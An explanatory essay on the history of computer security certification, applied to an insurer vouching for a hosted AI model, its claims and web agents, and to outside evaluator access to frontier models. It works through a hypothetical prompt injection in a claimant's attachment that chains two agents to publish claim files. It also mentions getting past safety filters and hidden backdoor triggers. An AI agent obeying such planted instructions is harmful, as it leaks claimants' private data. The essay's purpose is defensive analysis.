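Vendors also found the criteria open to interpretation. IBM expected a C2 rating for RACF, its access-control software, but got C1. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the lower rating to leftover data from deleted files, which IBM's engineers had not cleared because they thought it would take too much computing time. For the lower classes, evaluators also asked for more design documents than the Orange Book required. Some vendors hired contractors to write documents for the evaluators to read, and their programmers never used them.

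### What an A1 rating proved, and what it cost

Even for an A1 rating, the developer had to prove only that a detailed specification obeyed the security model, not that the code matched the specification. The first drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, for proofs about code. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains why such proofs were impractical. On one early project, specialists verified between two and six lines of code a day. At that rate, a security core of 50,000 lines would have taken between 36 and 109 person-years, and probably fewer than 200 people had the skills to do the work.

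Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built software for proving theorems, called the limited requirement a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that nobody should trust a program until someone has shown that it implements the verified design. Peter Neumann, a security researcher at SRI, replied that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that checking the design finds the important flaws sooner. Neumann's advice was better for a developer with a limited budget, but Boyer and Moore were right about what a buyer could conclude, since the buyer runs the code. On one early project, the programmers finished first, and the specialists derived the specification from the code.

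Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, SCOMP, earned the first A1 rating in 1985. The proof software was slow and couldn't process the whole specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. It settled for B3 when planning a version for newer hardware, after its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market it could reach with B3.

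Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, took longer. Development began in 1984, and the devices received their A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. On average, the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right amount of detail.

### Why Digital cancelled its VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation wanted an A1 system for its VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981 and by 1984 had a running prototype of the kernel, the small core that enforces security. Customers began full trials in late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990 and never sold it.

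Lipner, who had replied in 1975 to Lampson's paper on confinement, managed the group and decided to cancel the product. In a statement that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, he says the market was too small and that cancelling was "a better business decision" than living with an unprofitable product. The VAX models that the kernel ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, to save time, and potential customers complained. Many of them were also moving from shared computers to workstations. US export rules would probably have blocked many sales, even to allies.

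MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation made secure systems late and expensive, so buyers chose newer, cheaper ones, and the smaller market raised the price of secure systems further. Government agencies contributed by asking for high security in their tenders and then waiving the requirement.

The kernel worked, so its cancellation is much better evidence that customers wouldn't wait and pay for it than that high assurance was technically impossible. A model vendor faces similar incentives, with much shorter product cycles.

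### The Common Criteria and laboratory tests

European governments objected that a higher Orange Book class required both more security features and stronger evidence that they worked, so a simple device with very strong evidence had no suitable class. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in 1999, largely separates features from evidence.

Evaluators under the new scheme at first asked for as much design documentation as before. Then independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. According to Lipner, the member countries eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. They switched to narrow lists of features, with tests for each feature. In 2014 the US scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost.

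Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, though he credits it with starting international cooperation. He spent much of his career at Digital and Microsoft, so he may give more weight to the burden on vendors than an evaluator would. The finding about attacks is harder to attribute to his vendor background, because the governments that ran the evaluations acted on it.

Cross-domain solutions go through a more demanding process in the United States. An approved laboratory tries to break the product and tests it against the requirements of the NSA's Raise the Bar strategy. A separate assessment then covers the installation at the site that will use it. This process is practical partly because a guard has a much narrower job than an operating system.

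### The trusted part has to be small

A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James Anderson, specified that the core of a secure system must check every access, protect itself from tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The size of later systems made the last condition harder to meet. SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of trusted code, half of them outside its kernel, and the VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements.

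The size of the trusted part matters partly because there is no general way to check that a system is safe. A 1976 mathematical result showed that no algorithm can decide this for every possible system of access rules. Designers therefore have to keep the trusted part simple enough that they can show it is safe with an argument specific to it.

A hosted model fails this test even for the vendor, which can inspect everything. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody has a specification of "the right decision on a claim" to check them against. Nobody could certify an insurer's system if the model had to be in the trusted part.

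The insurer can still certify the parts it owns, such as its incoming guard, which limits payments whatever the model replies. The guard would have been a poor fit for the Orange Book because it has few features but very strong evidence that they work. The European approach allows for such a device. An evaluator could not certify the claim that the three codes stay secret at the vendor in the same way, because that claim also depends on trusting the vendor's own machines.

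### A certificate describes one version

Evaluations lagged behind products even in the 1980s. Neumann complained that by the time evaluators had finished with a system, the vendor was three or four versions ahead. Ratings could also be narrower than buyers assumed. In 1996, US defence agencies were increasingly adopting Windows NT, but its C2 rating applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

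A hosted service can change without the customer installing anything. The vendor may keep the same weights but alter the instructions it adds to each prompt, the safety filter or the precision of the arithmetic. If the vendor makes such changes at random times, once every three weeks on average, the chance that nothing changes during a six-week evaluation is about 14%.

A vendor's update can invalidate the insurer's evidence about the model's accuracy, but only a change to the guard or the payment system can affect the guard's limits. The insurer should therefore issue one statement about accuracy and another about the guard's limits, each with its own lifetime. The accuracy statement should give the model's dated name, the settings, the instructions and the test date, and say what would end its validity. An alarm from the nightly dummy claims would be a good reason to suspend the statement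 and test again.

If every change voided a certificate, vendors and customers would have a reason to put off security fixes. An insurer might have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Rerunning the whole test after each fix avoids this choice for a guard with a few hundred valid inputs, but for a model the insurer can rerun only a sample of cases.

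### Two secure systems can make an insecure network

Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes applied explicitly to standalone computers. In 1987 the US government extended them to networks in the Trusted Network Interpretation. It warned of the cascade problem, a danger that can arise even when every computer in the network has approval.

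Suppose system A holds Top Secret and Secret files, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Secret and Confidential files, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. Evaluators have approved each system to keep two neighbouring levels apart. A new link between them carries only Secret files, which both systems may hold. An attacker could now do the following:

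1. Break the protection on A and relabel a Top Secret file as Secret.
2. Send the file over the link to B, which accepts it as Secret.
3. Break the protection on B and relabel the file as Confidential.

Someone with only a Confidential clearance can then read a Top Secret file. Before the link existed, that person had no path to the file, however weak B was. If the rules require class B2 to separate neighbouring levels and B3 to separate levels two steps apart, the network now needs B3, though both of its systems are only B2.

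How much this matters depends on whether the systems fail together, as with two filters in a guard. Two B2 systems that fail independently might be as good as a single B3 system, but if both run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into both.

Millen and Schwartz (1988), in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks*, proved that cascading cannot occur if, for every pair of systems, the ranges of levels they may hold either have no level in common or lie one inside the other. This condition is sometimes also necessary. A and B fail it because both may hold Secret, but only A may hold Top Secret and only B may hold Confidential. When the condition holds, any path from Top Secret down to Confidential passes through at least one system that evaluators approved for the whole gap.

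The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* has an appendix on tests for cascading. The operators of A and B could remove the danger by cutting the link or replacing one system with a stronger one approved for all three levels. They could also put a data diode on the link so that files move only from B to A.

### An internal agent and a public one

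Agents can cascade in the same way. Suppose the insurer approves a claims agent that reads claim files and writes summaries for staff, and a web agent that reads staff notices and posts updates on the public website. Both pass testing because the claims agent never sends anything outside the company and the web agent has no access to claim files. Later, an employee saves the summaries in the folder where the web agent looks for notices, and the web agent could then post claim details on the public website.

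| | Claim files | Staff notices | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web agent | No | Yes | Yes |

The two ranges overlap, but neither contains the other, so they fail the nesting condition just as A and B do. A leak between the agents needs no attacker. Suppose the claims agent writes 200 summaries a week, and 1% include a detail that identifies a claimant. The claims agent's evaluator had no reason to object, since everyone reading the summaries was allowed to know that detail. If the web agent repeats 5% of these details, the insurer publishes one about every ten weeks.

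An attacker could do more damage by planting an instruction in a claimant's attachment. The instruction would have the claims agent include a sentence in its summary that directs the web agent to publish the file's contents. If each agent independently follows 2% of such instructions, one attempt in 2,500 works on both. But if both agents use the same hosted model, text that works on one is more likely to work on the other, and the rate could be much closer to one in 50.

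The insurer can keep a list of what each agent may read and write, and check the nesting condition whenever someone adds a connection. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, which a program can check instantly. The list has to include indirect links, such as a set of notes that two agents share on the vendor's servers. It also relies on declared permissions, which are a poor guide to what an agent with a general command shell can do.

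If the insurer wants the connection, it should evaluate the pair as one system that reads claim files and writes to the public. It could also put a guard on the folder to pass only a fixed set of statistics, such as the number of claims settled that week.

### Inheriting the cloud provider's controls

Many organisations already vouch for systems that run on someone else's machines. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, an independent assessor tests a service against a catalogue of security controls, such as locks on the data centre, background checks on staff and prompt installation of security updates. An agency that builds on the service can inherit those controls, so it relies on the assessor's findings instead of repeating the tests. The agency remains responsible for the other controls, such as deciding which of its employees get accounts.

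The insurer can do much the same with a model vendor's audit report. It first has to check what the report covers. An assessment of the cloud that hosts the model may not include the vendor's own software, and an assessment of the vendor's main service may leave out a new agent product. The insurer also has to list the controls the report leaves to customers, because each side may otherwise assume the other is handling them.

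Inherited controls are reasonable evidence that a system is protected against burglars, outside hackers and careless employees. They are weaker evidence of protection against a vendor that wants to cheat, since the vendor usually pays the assessor and proposes which systems to examine. They provide no evidence about whether the model sends the right claims to the fraud team.

### Claims of the form "if the vendor does X, then Y"

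Where inspection is impossible, an evaluator can make the missing evidence an explicit condition. The rating for Windows NT amounted to a claim of this kind, since it held only if the machine had no network connection. The insurer's version might look like this:

| If this is true | Then this follows | Evidence for the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor deletes the codes within 30 days | Someone who copies all the vendor's records gets the codes of at most 150,000 claims | Contract and audit report |
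| The vendor serves the tested model, and new claims resemble old ones | About 96% of decisions are right | Repeated dummy claims and staff checks |
| Both agents' permissions are as listed | No path leads from claim files to the website | The insurer's own settings |

This format lets a regulator accept the insurer's reasoning while still doubting the vendor. It also shows which fact to investigate if something goes wrong. If the conditions have at most a 3%, 2% and 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 6%, whether or not the failures are related.

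A conditional statement can also be true but nearly useless to a regulator, such as "If the vendor keeps the codes secret, the codes stay secret." The statement about 150,000 records is more useful because it combines a condition on the vendor with two things the insurer controls, how many insurance claims it sends and what each one contains. If the insurer sent whole files instead of codes, the same deletion period would leave 150,000 diagnoses exposed.

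An evaluator should also say what happens if the condition fails. If the vendor keeps everything for a year, the figure rises to about 1.8 million claims, though each record still contains only three codes. The insurer may decide to accept that outcome, but it could not accept a condition whose failure would expose every claimant's bank account.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Specialist evaluators can sometimes replace part of a condition with direct evidence. Much of their work tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time, and propose three levels of external access.

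| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only (black box) | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as log probabilities (grey box) | Substantial | A large increase in capability |
| AL3 | All internal values, with the ability to train the model further (white box) | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

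The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels of access match three standards mentioned in the code (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods), and they expect the standards to change.

Black-box tests can miss an ability the model has. For example, a safety filter may block an answer, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have given it. Access to a version without refusals removes this doubt. Limits on time and the number of questions also cause misses. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, and one who makes 500 has a 99% chance. With log probabilities, the evaluator can measure how likely a particular answer is without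 waiting for the model to produce it.

Evaluators often get little time with a model. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

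In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They describe several methods that need internal access. One looks for hidden triggers using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes. This might catch a rare, deliberate flaw that the insurer's random checks would miss.

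But the methods Tlaie and Farrell list for inspecting a model's inner workings can find some hidden behaviour, and none can establish that a model has no more of it. They overstate what inspection can do when they write that it reveals harmful capabilities independently of how a company deploys the model. White-box access gives an evaluator better evidence, but it does not supply a specification to check the system against, which an A1 evaluation started from.

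Reports on dangerous capabilities also don't show whether a model treats claims from the islands fairly. A model that can't help design a weapon could treat those claims unfairly, so the insurer still needs its own tests on past claims.

### The vendors' security case and the evaluators' reply

Vendors object that every outsider with deeper access is another way for their secrets to escape. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the risks in a report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The work had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators. The report names seven risks:

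- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator learns
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended.

Some concerns about outside evaluators have a technical basis even if the evaluators cannot access the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who studies a safety filter learns how to get past it, and a dishonest one could use a model without refusals to plan an attack. People who test models for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If each of ten has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%.

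Vendors add that supervising evaluators takes up staff with scarce skills, and that longer evaluations can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar problems. A vendor can let evaluators run tests on a model's internal values through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the weights. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, log every action, require confidentiality agreements, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce its staff's work. Hurel and colleagues similarly match controls to each risk and assign each control to the vendor, the evaluator or both.

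This reply is strongest on theft. An evaluator who never receives the weights can't lose them, and stolen credentials stop working when the account expires. It is weaker on knowledge, because an evaluator who has learned how to get past a filter still knows how after access ends. The vendor can penalize disclosure under an agreement but can't undo it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards can "likely" deal with the risks, but this is a judgement drawn from other industries, not a measured result. The severity ratings in the RUSI report are also judgements, made in expert workshops.

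Security is a good reason to keep an evaluator from downloading weights, but it hardly justifies limiting black-box access to five days. Any paying customer could ask the same questions after the release, so extra days reveal little that the vendor won't soon be selling. The real drawbacks of a longer evaluation are the staff time it takes and a later release date, and a vendor that cites security should say which secret another week would put at risk.

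Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that a vendor could train on. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined in early 2026. They plan to use PySyft, the program used in the double-blind evaluations of Gemini, to test AI systems when the parties can't share the data, the model or the questions. This could weaken the security objection, because an evaluator could run an approved test on a model's internal values and receive only the result.

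The evaluator would also have to choose its tests in advance and get the vendor to approve the code, which would make it harder to follow up on an unexpected result. CAISI will use what it learns to write voluntary standards, so vendors will be free to refuse the tests.
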